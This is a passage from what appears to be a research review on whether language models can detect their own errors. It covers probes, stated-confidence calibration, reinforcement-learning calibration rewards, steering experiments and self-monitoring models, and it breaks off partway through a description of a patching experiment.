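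*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why a model's state can be so similar when the model is right and when it is wrong. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", the answer is wrong but draws on a real association between Obama and Chicago. If the model has never come across the person in the question, it may produce a plausible city that has nothing to do with the name. According to the paper, the first kind of error comes from the same process as a correct memory.

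Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed 12,293 statements about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, the error counted as associated, meaning it depended on what the model had learned about that person. The other errors counted as unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

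The researchers then tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from right answers. They trained the probes separately for each kind. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
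| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A probe detects unassociated errors, which the model makes when it has no real associations to draw on, with an AUROC of 0.93. Wikipedia page views reach 0.87 without any access to the model, so most of the probe's success could come from detecting obscure people. The probe's score therefore doesn't by itself show that the model knows when it is wrong. When the model did have real associations, page views and answer probability detected errors no better than chance, and the best probe did only moderately better.

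The sorting method accounts for some of this. Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors because they depended on the name as strongly as right answers do, so attention to the name should look similar in both. They acknowledge this, but note that the activations at the name and at the last token, which they didn't use for sorting, were similar too. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the overlap isn't complete. Part of the remaining signal may come from the type of question, for instance if the model is better at naming spouses than mothers.

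Training the model to refuse had the same problem. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. But it refused only 28% of questions that led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it would have answered correctly. When they trained it to refuse questions that led to associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

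Associated errors are more common with well-known people. They made up about one in a hundred errors in the least popular of three groups and about three in ten in the most popular. People probably ask about well-known subjects more often, so in everyday use a larger share of errors may be of the kind that internal signals detect poorly.

### Familiar names and related words

Earlier research had found that a model's familiarity with a name can affect whether it tries to answer. In 2024, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Do I Know This Entity?* that Google's Gemma 2 models have internal features that respond to names the models know facts about, and others that respond to unfamiliar names. Strengthening these features could make a model refuse questions about people or things it knew, or invent facts about ones it didn't.

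Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined by default to answer questions about people, but recognising a name suppressed the refusal. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he hadn't written. Anthropic suggested that the model recognised his name without knowing his papers. People make the same kind of mistake when familiar words in a question make them feel sure they know the answer.

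These studies looked at familiarity with a name in models that, as far as is known, had not been trained with a calibration reward. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested cues in a model they had trained on correctness feedback. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, at several stages as it learned new facts, to say yes or no when asked whether it could answer a trivia question. They measured its feeling of knowing as the probability of "yes" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no".

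In one test, researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 questions and kept the 1,149 where all 16 were wrong. A model that detected its own errors should have had a low feeling of knowing on all of these questions.

| Share of the 16 answers that gave the most common wrong answer | Questions | Average feeling of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 840 | 0.41 |
| 20 to 40% | 178 | 0.49 |
| 40 to 60% | 71 | 0.57 |
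| 60 to 80% | 29 | 0.59 |
| 80 to 100% | 31 | 0.81 |

The more consistently the model gave one wrong answer, the stronger its feeling of knowing. This supports Yax and colleagues' result, using free answers instead of multiple choice.

The last row is less certain than it looks because it has only 31 questions. When a model gives the same "wrong" answer almost every time, the answer key may also be wrong, and errors in well under 1% of the 5,000 questions would be enough to produce these 31 cases. But the feeling of knowing also rises across the other four rows, where errors in the key are a less likely explanation.

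Fu and colleagues also changed the cues directly by showing the model a short text before the question. They used 1,460 questions and removed any text that contained the right answer.

| Text before the question | Average feeling of knowing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 41% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 44% |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.68 | 51% |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.77 | 40% |

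False information about the subject gave the model a stronger feeling of knowing than true information did, even though its accuracy fell slightly. Wrong letters similarly strengthened people's feeling of knowing in Koriat's letter experiment. Unrelated sentences halved the model's feeling of knowing, although its accuracy rose slightly.

The model's sensitivity to the text in its context can also help. For each of 440 mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues showed the model different amounts of its own reasoning and asked whether it could solve the problem. The AUROC rose from 0.60 with the question alone to 0.91 with the full reasoning. Unlike the false sentences, the model's reasoning was a valid cue to whether it would succeed.

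The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether training on correctness feedback made the model sensitive to these cues or preserved a sensitivity it already had, because they didn't run these tests on the model before its training.

### Could a model detect these errors from inside?

Yax and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to tell a model's false beliefs from its true ones by examining only its internal state. The model learns from text that contains both true and false statements, and it may come to hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. If both beliefs produce the same internal state, examining that state can't distinguish them.

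They add an informal argument about capacity. Suppose a system can store $n$ bits and uses $m$ of them for its knowledge. A complete description of the limits of that knowledge would have to fit in the remaining $n - m$ bits and still cover everything in the system, including the description itself. This makes perfect self-knowledge look unattainable, but it doesn't show that a model must miss most of its confident errors. A short rule, such as "my answers about medieval bishops are often wrong", can cover thousands of questions without describing each one.

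The experimental evidence suggests that the internal states are very similar but not identical. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats in all of 15 extra samples. They compared several ways of separating these errors from right answers, and did the same for errors that varied between samples. The table shows the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on trivia:

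| Method | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Answer probability | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Probe on the model | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Probes on this model and another model | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Agreement among samples was almost useless for detecting repeated errors, as expected. The probe still did much better than chance, and it reached 0.74 on the same trivia questions after training only on science questions. Unlike Yax and colleagues' probes, it used the model's activations from after the answer, which may contain more useful information. The study didn't test how well the questions alone would predict the errors, so some of the probe's success could come from their topic or wording.

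A model could also find an error by comparing its beliefs. For example, a model that firmly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia may also know that the Australian parliament meets in Canberra. It could notice the conflict if something prompted it to recall the second fact. The impossibility argument is strongest when a false belief fits with everything else the model has learned, and the correction has to come from outside the model.

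Feedback during training is one outside source, and is presumably how the arithmetic models learned to state low confidence on problems they reliably got wrong. Another is a second model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time, so comparing the two models' answers will often expose errors that Qwen's answers alone would not.

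Larger models won't necessarily solve the problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of their errors.

### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Nobody seems to have repeated Yax and colleagues' comparison on a model trained with a calibration reward. The theory gives no reason to expect a different result, because both kinds of training have the same ideal outcome. But models trained by reinforcement learning often reason in writing and state their confidence after answering, so they may have better cues for judging their answers.

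Reinforcement learning can reduce the number of errors a model states with high confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with a reward equivalent to Damani and colleagues' combined reward. The share of errors that the model stated with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

This does not show that the model learned to recognise the errors it made consistently. Only about 36% of its answers were right, and going by the published figures, its average confidence fell from about 87% to 40%. A model that lowers its confidence this much will rarely go above 70%. It did learn more than to lower its confidence on every answer, since its Brier score was 0.17 and always stating 36% would give 0.23. But Guo and colleagues did not report separate results for consistent and inconsistent errors, so the improvement may have come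 mainly from questions the model answered inconsistently.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model was much better at judging its answers on trivia than on other subjects, which fits the pattern Yax and colleagues found. The model could have relied on consistency outside trivia, but Bani-Harouni and colleagues didn't test this.

Some newer methods treat confident errors specially. *CalibraRL* (2026) adds a penalty for the mismatch between confidence and correctness. The method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* changes a model's answers more after confident mistakes and unexpected successes than after results that matched its confidence.

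*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses reward to change how consistent a model's answers are. The model answers each question several times. A right answer earns more reward for agreeing with the others, and a wrong answer earns more for disagreeing. If seven of eight responses give the same wrong answer and the eighth gives a different wrong answer, the eighth earns the most reward. Training should then make the model's wrong answers more varied, which would make consistency a better sign that an answer is right.

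But if all eight responses give the same wrong answer, they all receive the same reward, and a method such as GRPO, which learns by comparing responses to the same question, would have nothing to reinforce. A reward for stated confidence avoids this problem as long as the model's stated confidence varies, because less confident responses receive a smaller penalty. With either reward, training can correct the model only on questions whose answers the developers know. The correction carries over to a new question only if that question resembles the training questions in some way.

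More direct evidence comes from models that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to reason, though not necessarily to state accurate confidence. Kumaran (2026, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*) had models answer questions and state their confidence, then later showed them their answers and had them choose between giving each answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 when confidence was stated on a labelled scale.

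Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability explained. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but predicted correctness at close to chance. The main result, that confidence predicts commitment better than correctness, also held for four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on four sets of questions. Commitment isn't the same as output consistency, but a model can still be equally committed to a right answer and a wrong one.

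Part of the confidence that some models state may not depend on the question. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, estimated which training examples most influenced models' stated confidence. For OLMo2-13B, examples that resembled the request for a confidence figure tended to have more influence than examples about the subject of the question. The opposite was true of the smaller OLMo2-7B. Both models had finished their training with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. The method is approximate because it finds examples by matching words and estimates their influence without retraining the model.

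## Whether training creates self-knowledge or lets the model report it

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained one copy of a model only for correctness and another with the combined reward. The first copy's answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the second copy's stated confidence did. Training may have taught the second copy to state something that the first already computed but didn't report.

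On the connection account, a model has a usable signal of its own uncertainty before anyone trains its confidence, and training connects that signal to what it says. Park and colleagues describe their training in similar terms, as binding a model's internal knowledge to its explicit statements about what it knows. Training might instead create the ability to detect knowledge, or it might teach the model only how often it succeeds on different kinds of question.

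| What training does | Confidence before training | Effect of training decisions on reports | Effect of changing the original uncertainty signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connects an existing signal | Weakly follows the model's uncertainty | Reports improve, because both can use the signal | Reports and decisions change |
| Creates a new ability | Unrelated to the model's uncertainty | Reports improve if both can use the new ability | None before training |
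| Teaches success rates | Follows visible signs of difficulty, if anything | Reports improve on familiar kinds of question | Little, unless the signal also encodes the topic |

Transfer between decisions and reports is the weakest of these tests because it is consistent with all three accounts. The behaviour of untrained models and the effects of changing their activations are more informative.

### Signals in models before training

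The idea that models carry such a signal is several years old. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported that large models' answer probabilities were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice question. They also showed models several of their own sampled answers and asked how likely a particular one was to be true. The models were more accurate on questions where they put this probability above one half. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict their own ability to answer a question, and the predictions changed appropriately in response to source texts and hints in the prompt.

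For the connection account to be right, something earlier in the network would have to carry information similar to the answer probabilities. Good probabilities alone aren't enough, because the model produces them at its last step, too late for the rest of the network to use them in computing that token.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* tests the account in Llama-3.1-8B with two tasks. In one, the researchers compare the model's stated confidence with how widely it spread its probability over the options in a separate run. In the other, the model either answers a question or hands it over. The paper reports that stated confidence matched the model's uncertainty better than chance even before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Instruction tuning and fine-tuning on the tasks both improved the match.

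Fine-tuning on handover decisions also improved stated confidence, although the only training labels were "answer" and "delegate". Steyvers and colleagues had found no such benefit when they trained models to compare two questions. This may be because deciding whether to answer a question is more like stating confidence in the answer than comparing two questions is.

The signal is easy to miss in an untrained model. In the ten models that Yax and colleagues tested, stated confidence percentages had almost no correlation with accuracy before training. The Llama study instead measured how closely stated confidence matched the model's spread of probability over the options. That spread is a form of output consistency, and a model could report it correctly even when its answer is wrong.

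### Declining and delegating

If a model has a usable signal of what it knows, it should be able to act on that signal without stating a confidence score. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the opt-out tests that psychologists give to animals. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on earlier questions. It then answers each new question itself or delegates it, trying to get the team as many right answers as possible. Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's results on the same questions in a separate test.

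Ackerman ran the game with four sets of questions and 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. After controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and question length, he found that many models still tended to keep the questions they had got right, but the correlation never exceeded about 0.3. For models whose answer probabilities were available, decisions correlated more strongly with the spread of those probabilities, at up to nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better.

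Some models also succeeded in a version where they produced only the decision to answer or delegate. This is evidence against response competition, one of the simpler explanations for opting out. Other shortcuts are harder to exclude, and Ackerman acknowledges that the controls may have missed some. The models did use visible cues, often badly. Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

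Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same game, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated far too often and GPT-4.1 too rarely. The general pattern was the same when models had no teammate and could pass instead. Models like these may do poorly in the game because their threshold is badly placed, even if their signal is useful. Training could correct the threshold without improving the signal.

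Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence before giving them the option to decline (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*). GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA, and the researchers rescaled its answer probabilities to match its accuracy. They then asked the same questions with an added option to decline. Confidence in the first round predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, question meaning or the availability of relevant text.

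Being able to decline questions improved GPT-4o's accuracy surprisingly little. It declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. If its answers stayed the same, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right. The instructions may partly explain this, because they told the model to be cautious and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Still, a model's decision to answer or decline can depend strongly on its confidence and yet be a poor guide to which answers are right.

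### Changing the signal

These correlations don't show that the signal causes the decisions. To test that, researchers look for a direction in the activations that correlates with high or low uncertainty. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the activations. In activation steering, researchers add a multiple of this pattern while the model runs to see whether it can change behaviour. In ablation, they remove the pattern to see whether the model depends on it.

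In the Llama-3.1-8B study, intervening on relevant directions changed the model's reports while largely preserving the accuracy of its answers. After fine-tuning, the activations at the point where the model reports its confidence also contained more information about its uncertainty about its answer. The connection account predicts both results.

*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* is a companion study of a larger model. The researchers found directions associated with uncertainty when the model answered multiple-choice questions. The same directions carried over to other question sets, stated confidence and delegation decisions. Steering along them changed how often the model delegated. Ablating them had weaker and more selective effects, so apparently the model can use this signal but also has other ways to reach the same decision.

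Kumaran and colleagues found that steering Gemma 3 27B's activations had a large effect on how often it declined to answer. From questions the model had answered correctly, they selected 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the steering direction and tested it on 500 other questions. Gemma declined 28.2% of these without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

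Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the effect of steering to changes in confidence and about a quarter to changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But their measure of confidence included the probability of the option to decline, and Gemma declined whenever that option was the most probable. They also chose the steering direction by how strongly the model preferred answering to declining. Their analysis therefore can't cleanly separate changes in confidence from changes in willingness to decline. The steering shows that an internal state drives the decision, but that state might be closer to caution than to the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right.

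Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted only modestly whether it would be right (AUROC 0.59). The information they held about correctness beyond the model's measured confidence did not help predict its decisions. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence drives the decision, rather than privileged access to whether the answer is correct.

### Why the signal may not reach the model's words

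If models carry a usable signal but state poor confidence, something must go wrong between the signal and the stated confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. They then compared the two probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-7B it stayed below 0.04 in every layer, about what we would expect from two random directions.

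Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but fails to report it. The separation looks less complete in another of their measurements. When they compared average activations instead of probes, the similarity reached 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 if it answered and rated its confidence in one response. The relationship evidently depends on the prompt and the measurement method.

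Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the direction for stated confidence moved its average confidence on trivia from 18% to 88%. Directions taken from models before instruction tuning also worked on the assistants made from them, so instruction tuning hadn't removed the pattern. But steering every answer towards high or low confidence doesn't make the model's confidence match how likely each answer is to be correct.

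A model's stated confidence may be inaccurate partly because the model inflates it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small circuit of connected components that causes this inflation, and reports that intervening on it substantially improved calibration. Removing the inflation could make stated confidence more accurate without giving the model any new information about its answers.

### Training speech to match a probe

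Researchers can also train a model to state what a probe finds in its activations. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* describes a method that does this in three steps:

1. Train a probe on the model's activations to predict whether its answers are right.
2. Use the probe's output for each answer as the target for stated confidence.
3. Fine-tune the model on those targets.

Before training, probes on seven of the eight models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.88, but those models' stated confidence averaged about 95 to 99%. After training, the stated confidence of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. The method worked less well at 70 billion parameters. A two-stage version closed 66% of the gap at that size, but only when the researchers read confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible confidence figures.

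The researchers then tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Patching at the position where the model writes its confidence usually changed the confidence as expected and left 83% of the answers unchanged. Patching in the middle of the question had no effect beyond chance. They interpret this as evidence that poor stated confidence is a routing problem. The results do show that training can change reports with little effect on the answers. But a model has to produce its confidence from the activations at the position where it writes it, wherever the information came from, so patching there would probably work just as well if the model had learned a table of topics.

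Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, used a similar method on models that reason before answering. They trained a probe on Qwen3-14B's activations just after it finished reasoning, replaced the confidence figures in the model's responses with the probe's, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited responses. Calibration error fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other sets of factual questions.

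They also checked what the probe was detecting. When the model's samples for a question included both right and wrong answers, the probe separated them with an AUROC of only 0.65. A predictor given only the question would score 0.5, because it would rate every answer the same, so the probe had some information about individual answers. But it mostly separated questions the model could answer from ones it couldn't. Replacing each response's score with the average for its question further reduced calibration error on the other question sets, to 0.099.

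Xi and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the share of sampled answers to each question that were right. These targets estimated the model's accuracy better than the probe did, but the resulting model was less well calibrated. Xi and colleagues explain that a model can learn to report what its activations encode, but can only memorise the rest. The result is some of the best evidence for the connection account. A less interesting explanation is also possible, since a probe smooths out sampling noise, which could make its targets easier to learn whatever they contain.

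### A failed plan and a rescue

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, registered a plan for a similar experiment on Gemma 3 4B before collecting any evaluation data. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and its target confidence rose with the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli planned to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, so that it would not learn wrong answers.

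| Training | AUROC of stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | 57.2% |
| As planned, on 1,107 questions | 0.509 | 49.6% |
| On all 2,000 questions | 0.774 | 49.7% |

The plan failed because it removed nearly every example of low confidence, and the model learned to output 95% almost every time. Cacioli then departed from the plan by dropping the restriction, and the model learned to output either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and 77% of those it rated 95%. A copy trained with the targets shuffled among the questions learned them equally well, but its AUROC on new questions was only 0.501. The real targets must therefore have matched something the model could detect when given new questions, either in its own state or in the wording.

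The targets depend on the answer key, although Cacioli describes them as self-consistency. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, but its target is 5%. The experiment therefore trained the model on correctness feedback and doesn't show what happens when the target is agreement alone.

A probe on Gemma's middle layer had an AUROC of 0.837 before this training, so the trained model still reported less information than its activations contained. Cacioli notes that better reports don't show that the model's underlying ability to judge itself has changed.

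### Information that a model never uses

An objection to the connection account is that a probe learns from the correct answers, which the model doesn't have, so the probe may find a signal the model doesn't use.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in the model's earlier work on multi-step arithmetic problems. In models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, probes distinguished these problems from untouched ones with AUROCs above 0.98. The same probes were close to chance at predicting which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer. The models' stated confidence clustered at the two ends of the scale, and high-confidence answers were wrong about as often as low-confidence ones.

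The probes predicted failures poorly, which is unsurprising because they had learned to detect planted errors instead. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with the phrase "the model knows". The probes could detect from the model's activations that something was wrong with the earlier work, but neither the model's answers nor its confidence reliably reflected this.

The objection is strongest against studies that rely on probes alone. Steering partly answers it, because adding the pattern changes models' output and behavior. But steering can also push activations beyond their usual range and produce effects that would rarely occur without it. Removing the pattern better tests whether the model normally uses it, and in Llama-3.3-70B the evidence from removing it was weaker than the evidence from adding it. Successful training on probe targets shows that a model can learn to use the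 information, but not that it did so before training.

### What reinforcement learning adds

The connection account suggests that a calibration reward could greatly improve what a model says about its knowledge without improving its ability to detect that knowledge. Guo and colleagues support this with a simplified formula for one small step of reinforcement learning:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(z) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(z)\,e^{\eta r(z)}$$

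Here $\pi(z)$ is the probability of a complete response $z$ to a question, $r(z)$ is its reward and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, stating 90% confidence in 95% of its responses and 30% confidence in the other 5%. Under the combined reward, the 90% responses get −0.81 and the 30% responses get −0.09. With $\eta$ set to 1, one step raises the share of responses stating 30% confidence from 5% to about 10%. The step changes how often the model gives each response, but it adds no new ones.

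The formula covers one question at a time. The model's behavior on a new question depends on what its activations share with those on the training questions. If the activations already contain a signal that correlates with being wrong, training can probably link that signal to low confidence more easily than it can build a new error detector. But the reward doesn't prevent training from building one, and many steps of training can change the activations themselves.

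Guo and colleagues compared a model's activations before and after training with this reward. The overall pattern of activations changed little, and the model's output changed mainly in the confidence figures. Before training, the model tended to give high confidence to both right and wrong answers. Afterwards, it gave many of the wrong answers low confidence. When they instead trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable, its later layers changed much more. They conclude that the calibration reward sharpened a structure already present. However, this kind of comparison could miss a small new detector, because such a detector might barely affect the overall pattern.

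*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found a similar limit in agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. It separates confidence about which tasks an agent will complete from confidence about which of its attempts at the same task will succeed. Early in a task, the untrained agent's confidence already ranked tasks with an AUROC of 0.825. Different kinds of calibration training raised this to between 0.848 and 0.897, though only the largest gain was statistically significant. None significantly improved the agent's ability to tell successful attempts at the same task from failed ones. The researchers suggest that training improved a ranking the agent already expressed and made it available from the first step.

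Other evidence suggests that training can strengthen the signal itself. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) finds directions in models' activations that predict whether their answers are correct. These directions predicted correctness better after instruction tuning, and better still in models trained to express that they don't know. If training only taught the models to report a fixed signal, the signal should have been equally easy to find before and after.

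Comparing trained confidence with a probe can't easily show how much training creates self-knowledge and how much it helps the model report what it already had. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' trained model did slightly better than a probe on trivia, which might mean training had extended what the model could detect. But a simple probe can miss information that the rest of the network can use. A better test would keep a set of answers fixed and run the same kinds of probe on the model before and after reinforcement learning. If stated confidence improved and the probes did not, training would have improved only the reports.

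The difference matters most for errors that a model makes consistently. If training only teaches the model to report an existing signal, its stated confidence should improve until it is about as good as that signal and then level off. Errors that the signal can't distinguish from right answers would remain, however long developers rewarded accurate confidence.

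## Whether confidence comes from a separate process of self-monitoring

A signal that helped produce a wrong answer is a poor guide to whether that answer is wrong, but a separate check on the finished answer might catch the error. People seem to have such a check. Yeung and Summerfield (2012) write in *Metacognition in human decision-making* that people often notice their own mistakes even when nobody points them out.

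### Three ways to arrive at confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare three models of how people judge their decisions. Suppose someone has to say whether a pattern is moving left or right. The evidence reaches them as a noisy number $X$, which averages −1 for leftward motion and +1 for rightward, with a standard deviation of 1. They answer "right" if $X$ is positive and "left" if it is negative.

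In a first-order model, confidence comes from the same number that determined the choice. Say the pattern is moving left, but noise makes $X$ equal 0.5. The person answers "right", which is wrong. If both directions are equally common, the chance that "right" is correct, judging by $X$ alone, is:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2X}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 73\%$$

This chance is above 50% whenever $X$ is positive. If $X$ were negative, the person would have answered "left" and been more than 50% confident in that. So they can be unsure of their choice but can never conclude that the other answer is more likely.

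A language model that simply reported its answer probability as its confidence would have the same limit.

In a postdecisional model, evidence keeps arriving after the choice. If a second sample of −1.2 follows the first, the total is −0.7 and the chance that "right" is correct falls to 20%. The person can now tell that they probably made a mistake.

A second-order model uses a separate signal, which overlaps with the one behind the choice but isn't identical to it. It also treats the choice itself as evidence. Writing $d$ for the true direction, $a$ for the answer given and $X_{\text{conf}}$ for the separate signal, the probability of each direction is:

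$$P(d \mid X_{\text{conf}}, a) \propto P(d \mid X_{\text{conf}})\; P(a \mid X_{\text{conf}}, d)$$

The first term is how well the separate signal supports that direction. The second is how likely the person was to give this answer if that direction were correct. Confidence is the resulting probability that the direction they chose is correct. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, confidence was about 70% even when the separate signal favored neither direction, because the decision-maker was usually right. An observer would use the same calculation to judge somebody else's decision.

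Both the postdecisional and the second-order model can detect errors, so error detection doesn't show which one applies. The second-order model also predicts that making a choice changes confidence. Ratings given after a choice should separate right from wrong answers better than ratings given before it, and should be lower on average.

Fleming and Daw found this pattern in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, who asked people whether a word was the solution to an anagram. People's confidence ratings were more accurate after they had decided, though the drop in average confidence was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two more experiments in which people judged their accuracy better when they had information about their own response, but confidence fell in only one of them.

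### How a model checks its answers

Kumaran and colleagues looked for second-order confidence in Gemma 3 27B. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions without explaining its reasoning and stated its confidence in each answer. In a new prompt, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Finally, they asked what it believed the correct answer was.

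Gemma's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. When it checked them, it accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. About five in six of the answers it rejected were therefore wrong, compared with about a quarter of all its answers. Its rejections were informative, but it missed most of its errors.

A first-order system could also flag answers to questions like these. With many possible answers, even the most probable one may have only a 20% chance of being right, and the system could flag any answer with a chance that low. Its flags should then follow its answer probabilities. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues looked only at wrong answers. The table gives the AUROCs for predicting which of these Gemma would flag and, among the 856 it then changed, which it would correct.

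| Predictor | Which wrong answers Gemma flagged | Which changed answers became right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Probe on activations just after the answer | 0.96 | 0.61 |

Answer probability did not usefully predict the flags, but stated confidence predicted them fairly well. An appendix gives 0.53 for answer probability and 0.70 for stated confidence. Gemma's confidence must therefore depend on something besides the probability of its answer, which counts against the simplest first-order account.

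The figure of 0.74 measures how well Gemma's confidence agrees with its later verdict, but two judgements by the same model can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. Across all questions, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favored "yes" or "no" when it checked the answer, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

Kumaran found a similar gap in Gemma 4 31B. A probe on the activations just after the answer, before the model had been offered the choice, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would stand by its answer or say "I don't know". A similar probe had an AUROC of only 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was right. The activations at that point seem to reflect mainly whether the model will stand by its answer.

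The evidence on corrections is weaker, with an AUROC of only 0.61 for Gemma and 0.68 for Qwen2.5-7B. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model internally represents whether it knows enough to fix a mistake. They checked that the probe wasn't just detecting questions Gemma usually gets right, but their baseline's accuracy suggests that the check covered all the questions, not just these 856 errors.

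Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this improvement must come from a separate evaluation, since Gemma always gave its most probable answer and had no written reasoning to revisit. But they report that its second answers often contained reasoning, which the first prompt had forbidden. Some of the improvement could therefore come from working out the answer in writing.

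Models seem to be worse at noticing errors while they are still working on a problem. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) reports that none of four models detected its own errors when stating its confidence at each step of a solution. The models did respond to doubt that was inserted for them. They corrected an error between 3.7 and 22.5 percentage points more often when Theron inserted a confidence of 10% at that step than when the figure was 95%.

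### Where the check takes place

A language model processes text in order, so its activations at any position can depend only on the text up to that point. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find out when Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence. The paper focuses on the line break just after the answer, where the model has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a confidence rating.

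Steering the activations at this line break raised or lowered the confidence Gemma later stated. So did replacing them with activations from a question on which its confidence had been different. Blocking attention from the position where Gemma states its confidence to the question and answer had no more effect than a control. With a short prompt, blocking attention from that position to the line break changed the stated confidence in about 21% of cases, roughly twice as often as the control. Gemma had apparently evaluated the answer before being asked to, then retrieved the result.

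In the error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma also uses this evaluation to catch mistakes. They measured error detection with $d'$, where 0 is chance. The patching experiment had three steps:

1. They ran the check normally on 1,000 questions and stored the activations. Gemma's $d'$ was 1.17.
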